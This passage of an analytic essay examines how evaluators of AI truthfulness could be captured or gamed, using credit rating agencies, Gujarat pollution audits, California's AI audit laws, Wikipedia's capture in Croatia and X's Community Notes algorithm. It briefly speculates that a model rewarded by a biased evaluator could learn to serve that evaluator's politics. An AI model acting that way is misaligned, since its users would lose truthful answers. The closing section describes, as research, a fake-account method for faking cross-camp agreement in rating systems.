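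Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought Evans and colleagues were too optimistic about how free from capture the bodies would be at the start. In his view, biased groups have already captured almost every evaluation body to some degree, and the more influential a body is, the more likely it is to be captured. He still wanted several bodies, because one of them might escape capture. If there are five bodies and each independently has a 0.8 probability of capture, the probability that at least one stays free is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, compared with 0.2 for a single body.

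The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how likely each body is to be captured. If the risk is low, it makes sense to worry about one bad body among mostly good ones, as Evans and colleagues do, while Kokotajlo's hope for one good body among mostly bad ones makes sense if the risk is high. But the lone good body helps only people who can recognise it, and the four captured bodies will also claim to be independent. Nobody has measured this risk for truth evaluators, and a single figure would hide differences between topics, since a body could be badly biased about immigration and reliable on other subjects.

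All these figures assume that the bodies' risks of capture are independent. If one cause would capture all five together, such as a government that licenses them all or an AI model that they all use for grading, the probability of losing the majority goes back up to 0.2, the same as for a single body. If only half of each body's 0.2 risk comes from an event that would capture all five, the probability of losing the majority is still about 0.11, and the shared event accounts for 0.10 of that. Adding more bodies would hardly reduce this risk, but giving them separate funding, appointments and software would.

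### A certifier for every camp

The calculation also assumes that all captured bodies serve the same faction, but rival factions might each capture one. Kokotajlo expects each major ideology to end up with its own platforms, AI models and rules about what those models may say. Governments might encourage this split, but he thinks individual choice would be enough to cause it. Small groups couldn't support all of this themselves, so most people would join the nearest large camp and put up with some propaganda and censorship they disagreed with.

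When several certifiers compete, a partisan developer doesn't need to capture one, because it can find a friendly one or set one up. Buyers then learn from the certificate which side a system is on, but little about whether its statements are true.

Evans replied that standards could be opt-in, with people choosing among competing bodies and no government imposing a standard on every system. This is a good answer to fears of state censorship but a weak one to Kokotajlo, who expects the camps to form through that kind of choice.

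Evans also replied, more persuasively, that standards can differ by use. AI that helps assess the safety of nuclear weapons might need a strict, cautious standard, while AI that teaches children a foreign language or helps philosophers with thought experiments could have a looser one. Narrow standards give the camps less to fight over. Conservatives and progressives both want to know whether a hat blocks ultraviolet light, and neither gains from a chatbot that gets drug doses wrong. A certifier that stuck to such subjects could plausibly keep customers in every camp.

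For general-purpose chatbots, which discuss both everyday and controversial subjects, Evans and colleagues suggest certificates of different stringency. The stricter certificate would go to systems that largely avoid controversial statements, and most people might trust it. A second certificate, which people would probably trust less, would cover systems that discuss controversial subjects but add caveats and avoid egregious falsehoods. The camps would then share at least one certifier. They would still disagree about which statements are controversial, and a camp could weaken the shared certificate by disputing more and more ordinary facts.

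An openly partisan certifier has one advantage over a body that falsely claims neutrality, because users can allow for its bias. But people who chose a certifier because it agrees with them have little reason to allow for its bias.

### Shopping for a lenient judge

Developers may care more about passing than about ideology. If they choose the evaluator, they will tend to prefer one that passes them, which can make a certificate unreliable even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose that five honest certifiers each mistakenly pass a bad system 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer who submits a bad system to all five and publishes only the best result has a 41% chance of getting a certificate (1 − 0.9⁵). The independence that protects the bodies against capture therefore makes shopping among them more rewarding. Requiring developers to register every application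 and publish every result would remove most of the advantage.

It would not stop certifiers from lowering their standards to win business. Clark and Hadfield's main warning is the example of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1930s, American regulators began using the ratings to restrict what banks could buy, and in 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of a few recognised agencies. In the same decade, the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Issuers now needed good ratings to sell to banks and pension funds, and they were paying the agencies that rated them. Enron had high ratings until just before its bankruptcy in 2001. In the 2008 crisis, whole classes of mortgage securities fell very quickly from the top rating to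 junk.

In their 2012 paper *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie tried to isolate the effect of payment by comparing Moody's, which began charging issuers in 1970, with Standard & Poor's (S&P), which didn't until 1974. They found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while investors still paid for S&P's ratings. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

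More competition doesn't seem to have helped either. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, a 2011 paper by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies gave more favourable ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Clark and Hadfield cite a later finding by Ramin Baghai and Becker that S&P, after errors had damaged its reputation, won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. A defender of competing certifiers would expect a damaged reputation to make a body more careful. None of these studies was a randomised experiment, but their findings are consistent.

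Clark and Hadfield put much of the blame on weak oversight of the credit rating agencies. The SEC shielded the agencies from lawsuits over bad ratings, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Ten agencies had official approval, but Moody's and S&P dominated the market. So many financial rules relied on their ratings that nobody believed a threat to withdraw their approval. Truthfulness certificates could become just as entrenched if app stores, insurers and procurement offices all came to require them.

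Clark and Hadfield therefore want governments to audit results, limit market shares where necessary and stay able to replace a failing regulator. This oversight requires staff as well as legal powers. They describe how the Federal Aviation Administration let aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In 2014, one federal inspector responsible for nearly 400 such employees reviewed the work of nine of them.

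### Changing who pays: the Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how a judge's pay affects its judgments comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes.

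1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives, not better auditors. The plants responded by polluting less.

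This is strong evidence that licensed professionals will certify falsehoods for the clients who hire them, and that a different arrangement can largely stop it. The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants in the new system got all four at once. It also depended on a second team being able to measure the same chimney. A second laboratory can likewise test the hat. But no instrument can settle whether minimum wages raise unemployment, and a second evaluator with the same politics as the first would confirm its verdict.

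In a regulatory market, companies choose their regulators, which pushes regulators to be cheap and convenient but also lenient. The Gujarat rules would remove all of these pressures by assigning evaluators at random. Evaluators could still compete on accuracy if they got more assignments when rechecks confirmed their verdicts. A faction might try to capture the office that runs the lottery and holds the money, but outsiders can check whether a draw was random much more easily than whether a verdict was fair.

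### California's verifiers and auditors

California adopted parts of this model in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI systems. The first (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must write criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them, including for conflicts of interest. Each verifier must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding.

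Sen. Jerry McNerney's office emphasised that the scheme is voluntary when it announced the bill's signing in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. No developer has to hire a verifier. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The June draft would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). The final law has neither the commission nor the tiers.

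The second law covers a wider group of auditors. According to its official digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a public registry must open by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek a job with a client while they are auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final digest doesn't include that ban.

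SB 813's payment rules are closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. The developer may choose the verifier and pay it at market rates. The payment can't depend on the result, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The law doesn't require random assignment, a central pool of money, or repeat tests by a second team, though the agency could include some rechecking in its criteria.

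Neither law sets a truthfulness standard. SB 813 refers to "risks" without listing them, so the agency could in principle recognise a verifier that measures how often chatbots state negligent falsehoods, or it could leave the subject out. If California later required chatbots to be truthful, registered auditors would already be in place to check compliance, but under the present rules developers could still choose and pay them.

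## Open editing communities: Wikipedia as the model

Volunteers write Wikipedia, argue over its sentences and enforce its rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs the site, rarely intervenes in the content of articles. California's law lets AI developers choose and pay the people who judge them, but Wikipedia doesn't let the subject of an article do either. Its editors are the largest working example of the scattered, hard-to-identify evaluators that Evans and colleagues hoped would resist capture.

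### Why it is an attractive template

If a company plants a false sentence in Wikipedia, anyone who notices it can remove it in seconds. The company has to overcome all of these people to keep the sentence there, whereas bribing a regulator requires only one official to stay bribed. Wikipedia also keeps old versions of each article and the arguments about them, so outsiders can usually see who changed what and when. Editors can reopen any decision, which makes the site less likely to get locked into old conclusions.

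Wikipedia's editors often correct errors quickly. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that editors repaired 42% of damage before it could mislead essentially anyone. Some damage lasted much longer, such as a false claim in 2005 linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, which stood for about four months. That same year, experts who reviewed 42 pairs of science articles for the journal *Nature* found about four errors per Wikipedia article and three per Encyclopaedia Britannica article. Britannica disputed the method. The result is still respectable for volunteers, though the subjects were mostly uncontested.

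YouTube relies on Wikipedia's verdicts, which it doesn't control. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) note in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* that YouTube attaches a link to Wikipedia's "Flat Earth" article to English videos arguing that the Earth is flat.

### How editors settle a disputed sentence

Suppose the hat company adds "This hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light" to an article on the English Wikipedia, and another editor objects. The dispute can go through five stages.

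1. Verifiability. The objector can delete the sentence, and anyone who wants it back must cite a reliable published source that directly supports it. Editors can't rely on their own tests of the hat, because Wikipedia bans original research.
2. Source reliability. If the company cites a trade magazine, editors can debate the magazine on a public noticeboard. They keep a list of past rulings, which range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". In 2017 they decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable and largely stopped using it.
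3. Consensus. Editors argue on the article's talk page. If they get stuck, they can invite outsiders through a "request for comment", which usually runs for 30 days. An uninvolved editor then closes it by weighing the arguments against policy, which can mean siding with the smaller group.
4. Administrators. These are trusted volunteers who can lock a page or block an editor who keeps restoring the sentence. Undoing other people's work more than three times in a day on one page normally earns a block.
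5. Arbitration. An elected committee hears the most stubborn disputes and can ban editors from a whole subject. It rules on conduct and leaves the sentence to the other editors.

Editors ask what reliable sources have published, and do not directly test whether the sentence is true at any of these stages. They give competing views space in proportion to their standing in those sources. Relying on sources lets amateurs settle technical disputes reasonably well, but it also means Wikipedia repeats any error the sources share.

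### Where a determined group gains most

A group can affect more articles by getting a source ruled unreliable than by winning a talk-page argument, which changes only one. The ruling affects every article that cites the source and removes evidence from one side of many future disputes. In 2024, for example, editors declared the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and that one discussion, whether or not its conclusion was right, affected the whole subject.

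Control of the administrators is even more valuable to a faction. A group that can block its opponents decides who takes part in the talk-page argument, the source ruling and the next election of administrators. Such control is hard to win on the English edition, where candidates need 70% approval, so slightly more than 30% of voters can keep out a faction's candidate. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that every winner in the May 2026 administrator elections had between 80% and 90% approval. A faction there would probably do better to concentrate on sources.

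### Judging a challenged AI statement

Editors could use the same procedure to judge complaints about AI. A customer whose AI salesman made the ultraviolet claim would post the relevant part of the conversation. Editors would open a page for the claim, so that one ruling covered every conversation where the system made it. They would agree on how a typical customer would understand the claim, then collect the sources that existed when the system made it. The hat company could argue its case if it declared its interest. An uninvolved editor would close the discussion with one of three findings: the sources supported the claim, they didn't but the system could not feasibly have known, or the claim was a negligent falsehood. Anyone with new evidence could reopen the page.

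Wikipedia's reliance on published sources suits this job well. Negligence depends on what an AI system could have recognised from the available evidence, and editors have long practice in weighing such evidence. But they would have to drop or at least relax the ban on original research, because the best evidence about a product such as a hat may be an unpublished laboratory test. Many complaints would also depend on private facts, such as the terms of one patient's insurance policy, which nobody should post on a public page.

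Labour is a bigger difficulty. 30-day discussions are too slow to handle millions of conversations, so software would have to group similar claims and pick the important ones. Volunteers give their free time to an encyclopedia they regard as their own, but they may be much less willing to do unpaid quality control for AI companies, especially when a company facing a large fine can pay people to argue with them full-time.

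### Slant, and what happens as editors arrive

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School measured Wikipedia's political slant by counting phrases that one American party used much more than the other. For instance, Republicans in Congress tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), they applied the measure to about 28,000 articles on American politics. The early articles leaned Democratic on average. The average moved towards neutrality over Wikipedia's first decade, mainly because newer articles had the opposite slant. Most existing articles changed only slightly.

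In *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia articles became more neutral as they gained contributors, but that most articles received little attention. In a 2018 comparison of 3,918 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Britannica, they found Wikipedia more Democratic in slant and more biased overall. The gap in bias narrowed as the Wikipedia articles went through more revisions. Because Wikipedia's articles were longer, the two encyclopedias hardly differed per word.

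Greenstein and Zhu later worked with Grace Gu to study why the content became more moderate. They attributed 80% to 90% of the change to the most slanted editors contributing less, and the rest to editors moderating their own views. An article's neutrality may therefore depend on its mix of editors, and could fade if one side stopped editing.

That mix also seems to affect quality. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred editors' leanings from how much they contributed to conservative and liberal articles, and checked with a survey that this matched their offline politics. Articles by balanced groups of committed liberals and conservatives scored higher for quality than those by like-minded groups. The effect was clearest for politics but appeared even in science. Mixed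 groups had longer debates and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies.

The study was observational, so some of the effect could come from the kinds of article that attract both camps. An article can also rate highly on Wikipedia's quality scale, or use language midway between two parties' vocabularies, without being true. Still, both lines of research suggest that an evaluator needs people who disagree as well as large numbers.

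More recent evidence still points to a moderate left lean. David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, found a mild to moderate tendency for articles to describe right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones. The method can't distinguish unfair treatment from accurate reports of worse conduct. Rozado also found some of the same associations in an OpenAI language model, so if Wikipedia's editors were to judge AI systems trained on Wikipedia, the editors and the systems could plausibly share some errors.

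### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia largely governs itself. The Croatian edition opened in 2003, and its founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007. People interviewed by Kharazian and colleagues said that a second generation of administrators then took over, and that for a time one of them was practically the only active "bureaucrat", the role that appoints and removes administrators. They said another administrator gathered a personal following, coordinated it in private chats, and installed friendly administrators and two friendly "checkusers", who can look up technical data to see whether one person runs several accounts.

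According to a 2021 assessment that the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned from an anonymous outside expert, a group had de facto control of Croatian Wikipedia from 2011 to 2020. The group appeared to consist of real-life friends, ideological sympathisers and political allies, as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. One Croatian Wikipedia article claimed that Hitler attacked Poland after Poles had committed genocide against Germans. Another covered Jasenovac, where Croatia's fascist Ustaša regime murdered prisoners during the Second World War, and between 2017 and 2020 it called the site a "collection and labor camp". It also gave deniers' estimates of the dead the same weight as historians'.

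The group used ordinary procedures to stay in power. Its fake accounts swayed discussions and elections. An administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others deleted additions on gay rights over small points of language or style. Many opponents stopped editing, which made later votes easier to win.

Editors had complained about the Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, and in 2013 the Croatian press took up the story and the education minister told pupils not to use the site. Volunteers from other editions debated the problem that year on Meta-Wiki, a site shared by all Wikimedia projects, but did not resolve it. In November 2020 another debate there ended in a global ban for Kubura, the administrator who led the group, after editors exposed his network of fake accounts. Other members lost their powers, and new administrators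 began to repair the articles. Smallbones (2021), who covered the assessment in *Croatian Wikipedia*, credited the volunteers, who had tried for ten years to fix the problem with little help from the Foundation. A Foundation official conceded that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

Croatian Wikipedia's public edit history worked throughout, since anyone could read it and many people did. But the evidence implicated the people who had the power to act on it. Elections failed because fake accounts could vote, and the checkusers who should have caught those accounts belonged to the same group. The edition had no written process for removing an administrator and no policy on when administrators could block people. The outside appeal depended on volunteers who mostly couldn't read Croatian and had no settled way to overrule a whole edition.

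### Why larger editions differ

The Foundation's assessment attributed much of the problem to splitting the mutually intelligible Serbo-Croatian languages into separate editions. The split let editors sort themselves by political outlook, which removed the disagreement that usually corrects bias in articles. The expert recommended choosing administrators jointly across the editions and considering full reunification.

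Kharazian and colleagues noted that the Serbian edition came from the same split but seemed to have avoided capture. From 15 interviews, mostly with editors and officials, they identified three conditions that together left the Croatian edition exposed: it was a valuable target, it admitted few newcomers to positions of power, and it relied on personal relationships where other editions had formal rules. An early leader of the Serbian edition, by contrast, set out to make anyone who stayed for a month an administrator. Voters there needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits, and they could remove administrators they no longer trusted.

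Smaller editions are also easier to capture. Croatian Wikipedia has averaged 181 active editors a month since 2016, while the English edition has had tens of thousands. A clique with a few dozen fake accounts can dominate the Croatian edition but would have little influence in the English one, where other trusted editors already hold the important positions. However, even the English edition has articles that hardly any editors watch.

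The Serbian comparison now looks weaker. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned six prominent editors of the Serbian edition, including three administrators, from all its projects. The Serbian magazines *Vreme* and *Radar* had already published complaints about nationalist and pro-government articles. But the Foundation gave no public reasons, and an experienced Serbian editor told the reporters that the six had mixed politics and did not seem to act as a group. So it is unclear whether the bans show that open recruitment and written rules failed. The edition was fragile in any case, with only 11 active administrators at the time of the report.

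The Foundation can rescue an edition when its own editors can't, but this gives a single body power over who edits. A government or faction that captured the Foundation could use unexplained bans to remove honest editors. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing evidence can endanger people. When the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users in 2021, it warned that outside groups could exploit or harm trusted insiders, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). Anonymity protects editors from that kind of pressure, but it also let Kubura pose as many different editors.

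### How much bias amounts to capture?

Kokotajlo expects biased groups to capture most influential evaluators. He regards Wikipedia as the great exception, but thinks these groups have captured even Wikipedia more than most people appreciate. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site, is a harsher critic and has long accused it of left-wing bias. Editors banned him for canvassing, or recruiting sympathetic people to sway a discussion. He called the process a "kangaroo court" in a statement to 404 Media (*Wikipedia cofounder Larry Sanger banned from site for canvassing*). The editors first banned him before the minimum 72 hours of discussion had passed, then lifted the ban and reimposed it once they had.

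Capture comes in degrees, so Evans would measure it by the share of an evaluator's answers that are wrong because of bias. He expects many questions to AI systems to have little to do with politics. If 2% of Wikipedia's sentences were politically contested and bias had made a fifth of those false, one sentence in 250 would be false because of bias.

This is a good reason not to dismiss Wikipedia over its slant, but an average can hide serious errors on particular subjects. Croatian Wikipedia presumably had thousands of accurate articles about rivers and chemical elements while it was misdescribing Jasenovac, so it would have done well on the same measure. A more speculative worry is that a system rewarded for matching a slightly biased evaluator might learn to serve the evaluator's politics rather than to tell the truth with a few exceptions, which could affect its answers on other subjects.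 Nobody has shown that a bias as mild as Wikipedia's would do this.

### Official pressure and an AI rival

American officials pressured Wikipedia in 2025. In April Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney for Washington, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation to question its tax-exempt status and accuse it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. In August two Republican leaders on the House Oversight Committee asked for records on attempts to manipulate articles, including identifying details of editors whom the arbitration committee had disciplined. Senator Ted Cruz sent a letter about left-wing bias in October.

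The Croatian case shows that the complaints about manipulation have some basis. But a government that can identify editors can threaten them one by one, which would remove much of the protection that a scattered community offers. Indonesia's government used a simpler method and blocked logins to Wikimedia sites, according to The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) for 10 March.

Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, on 27 October 2025, with about 885,000 articles written by Grok. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit articles, so xAI controls both Grok and the encyclopedia.

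*What Did Elon Change?* (2025), by Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but much of their content closely followed Wikipedia's. The two differed most on elected officials and controversial topics. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to sites such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Using Wikipedia's own source rulings to judge its competitor is somewhat questionable for mainstream conservative outlets, but independent researchers' ratings of source quality supported the same conclusion, and few people would defend Stormfront as a reference. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had started to cite Grokipedia in some answers, so a rival to Wikipedia can gain influence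 even if few people visit it.

### Fewer readers, fewer editors

AI answers may harm Wikipedia more than any rival encyclopedia does. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024, and blamed generative AI and social media. Chatbots and search engines can draw on Wikipedia's articles without sending anyone to the site. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) said in March that the loss of readers was affecting the number of new accounts and contributions.

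Since 20 March 2026, the English Wikipedia has banned editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for basic copyediting and translation. This reduces the risk that an AI system's mistake will enter Wikipedia and later appear to confirm the same system's answer. But enforcing the ban takes people, and Bluerasberry and colleagues counted 411 active administrators in April, a record low, down from about 500 in 2019. If fewer readers become editors, Greenstein and Zhu's findings suggest that more articles will keep whatever slant their first editors gave them.

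## Ratings that reward agreement between opposed camps

Wikipedia articles on politics seem to be better when committed liberals and conservatives edit them together, but Wikipedia can't ensure that both take part. Bridging ranks content by whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, and publishes it only if they do. A faction therefore gains little by recruiting more of its own members.

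The largest working example is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, usually one or two sentences with links to sources, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public only if raters with different views find it helpful. The company, then called Twitter, began piloting the system as Birdwatch in January 2021 and started showing notes widely in late 2022. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems.

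Bridging is attractive mainly because people are more likely to accept its verdicts. Most evaluators lose the trust of the side they rule against, whereas a bridging verdict starts with some support on both sides. In a 2024 experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found that people on the left and the right trusted community notes more than plain warnings that a post was misleading. Unlike the warnings, the notes explained what was wrong with the post, which may account for much of the difference.

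### How the algorithm finds agreement

X counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. An algorithm then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings under this formula:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- r̂_un is the predicted rating that user u gives note n.
- μ is the average rating across all users and notes.
- i_u is the user's intercept, which is high for people who rate most notes helpful.
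- i_n is the note's intercept, the approval left over once the formula has allowed for everyone's viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm infers each rater's position from which notes they rated helpful, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X uses a single scale, which typically corresponds to political orientation. X shows a note when its score, i_n, passes a threshold, normally 0.40. The threshold rises to 0.50 if many raters tag the note with a fault such as unreliable sources.

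Suppose there are two camps, at f = +1 and f = −1, with μ = 0.5 and every user's intercept at zero. The first note points out that a photograph is doctored, and both camps rate it 1:

1 = 0.5 + i_n + f_n

1 = 0.5 + i_n − f_n

The solution is i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, so X shows the note. The second note attacks one party's tax plan. One camp rates it 1 and the other rates it 0:

1 = 0.5 + i_n + f_n

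0 = 0.5 + i_n − f_n

Now i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5. The formula attributes all of the note's support to its viewpoint, and X doesn't show the note.

A third note falsely claims that members of Congress pay no income tax. Both camps distrust politicians, so both rate it 1. The equations are the same as for the doctored photograph, so the intercept is again 0.5 and X shows the false note. But a true note that embarrasses one camp gets the same score as the attack on the tax plan. The formula has no term for truth, so it selects true notes only to the extent that people who disagree about politics still approve of notes because of the evidence in them.

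The real algorithm also penalises large values, with a weight of 0.15 on intercepts and 0.03 on positions. Because the intercept penalty is five times heavier, the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint where it can. With everything else in the example fixed, the penalty would lower the first note's intercept from 0.50 to 0.5 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.43. If only one rater in twenty in each camp then voted "not helpful", the intercept would fall to 0.39 and the note would stay hidden.

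### The switch from majority rule

Until 28 February 2022, Twitter used a majority rule that counted a note as helpful if at least 84% of its raters approved. A camp with 900 active members could therefore publish the attack on the tax plan over the objections of 100 opponents. Bridging prevents this because the two equations stay the same whatever the size of the camps.

In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch. They mapped who tended to approve or reject whose notes, and measured how cleanly the contributors split into two opposing groups. The score, where 0 means a split no cleaner than chance would produce, fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Contributors criticised one another more after the switch, with the share of negative relationships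 rising from 32% to 39%, but their criticism followed the divide between the two groups less closely.

Part of the extra criticism may come from the entry rules. New contributors can only rate notes, and they earn the right to write them by casting ratings that match the eventual verdicts. Bertani and colleagues suggest that rating notes "not helpful" is the easier way to earn that right, since a rater can spot an obvious flaw faster than they can check that a source supports a claim.

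It is less clear whether the notes got better. Bertani and colleagues took 80 notes from each period and had ten outside evaluators judge whether each was helpful. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The samples were drawn from all notes, whether or not the algorithm had approved them, so the test can't show whether bridging selects better notes than majority rule did. Fewer notes received a verdict under bridging than under majority rule.

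The switch was not a randomised experiment, and the number of raters roughly doubled between the two periods. The main results held among people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers are less likely to explain the change.

### Mostly accurate, mostly unseen

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. A 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* examined 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccination and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. That is impressive for volunteers writing about a subject that divided Americans, but they could cite a large body of vaccine research. They would have much less to rely on for breaking news or the effects of a minimum wage.

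Most notes never appear. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) analysed all 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. Of the English notes, X showed 7.8%, rejected 4.1% and never reached a verdict on the other 88.1%. The share shown ranged from 6% in Polish to 24% in Serbian. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none shown, even though X applies easier scoring models where there are few raters.

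The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes two groups of notes without a verdict. Some have attracted too few raters. Others have dozens of mostly positive ratings, but a filter holds them back because the support comes from one side. Withholding this second group is a direct drawback of bridging. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never received enough agreement to appear.

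The same weakness showed up before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, collected posts with false claims about the elections and found that 93.1% carried no note. Four of the false claims came from Elon Musk, who owns X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. NewsGuard chose and judged the posts itself, so the exact percentage depends on its choices. Still, a high percentage is consistent with how the algorithm works, since it performs worst on claims that divide the camps.

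Notes that do appear often come late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours between a post and the display of its note, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. R Street found that notes in 2025 and 2026 took a median of about six hours to reach a verdict after being written. That figure excludes the time before anyone writes the note, and long waits raise a median less than they raise an average. A May 2026 study in *Nature Communications* by Yuwei Chuai and colleagues followed 237,180 noted posts and their reposts. It found that notes reduce a post's spread once attached but often appear too late for its most viral stage, as Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) reported.

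The notes themselves can also be corrected only for a limited time, because X normally locks a note's status after two weeks. Under this rule, a note from February 2021 that wrongly ruled out a laboratory origin for COVID-19 would have been locked well before Facebook changed its own policy in May.

### Do the volunteers need professionals?

Volunteers can use professional fact-checkers' research. Stewart and colleagues checked the links in notes against 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network and found that only 3.2% of notes cited one. X showed 12.7% of those notes, compared with 8.1% of the rest. Among Italian notes, however, those citing fact-checkers were shown slightly less often than average.

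This doesn't prove that the citation made the difference, because professionals tend to investigate claims that evidence can settle, and raters from both camps can agree on those more easily anyway. The low rate of citation also suggests that Community Notes would survive without professional fact-checkers. But platforms are adopting notes to replace fact-checkers they used to pay. Meta was one of the profession's two largest sources of income in 2024, and ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. It has since begun testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. If fact-checkers close, the volunteers lose some of their most persuasive sources, and those who write in languages with only one fact-checking organisation have no obvious substitute.

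### Manufacturing agreement

The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a person with several accounts can give each a different apparent viewpoint. Selvam and colleagues worked out a two-stage method for doing this.

1. The attacker trains a small model to predict, from a note's text, the position and intercept that the algorithm will assign to it. Each account then rates existing notes as someone at its chosen position would. An account aiming for +0.4 calculates μ + i_u + i_n + 0.4·f_n for each note and casts the nearest available rating.
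2. Once the accounts are spread along the scale, they all rate the target note helpful. To the algorithm, this looks like agreement between opposed camps.

They tested the first stage by adding 100 simulated accounts, with 100 ratings each, to X's real data. The accounts reached positions from −0.4 to 0.4. They then tested the second stage by calculating how many extra ratings would push recent notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% of notes with below-median intercepts, or 10.7% if the accounts could take any position from −1 to 1. Among all notes below the threshold, the figures were 27.2% and 31.6%. No note that raters had clearly rejected could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings. The attack works best on middling notes that are already close to passing.

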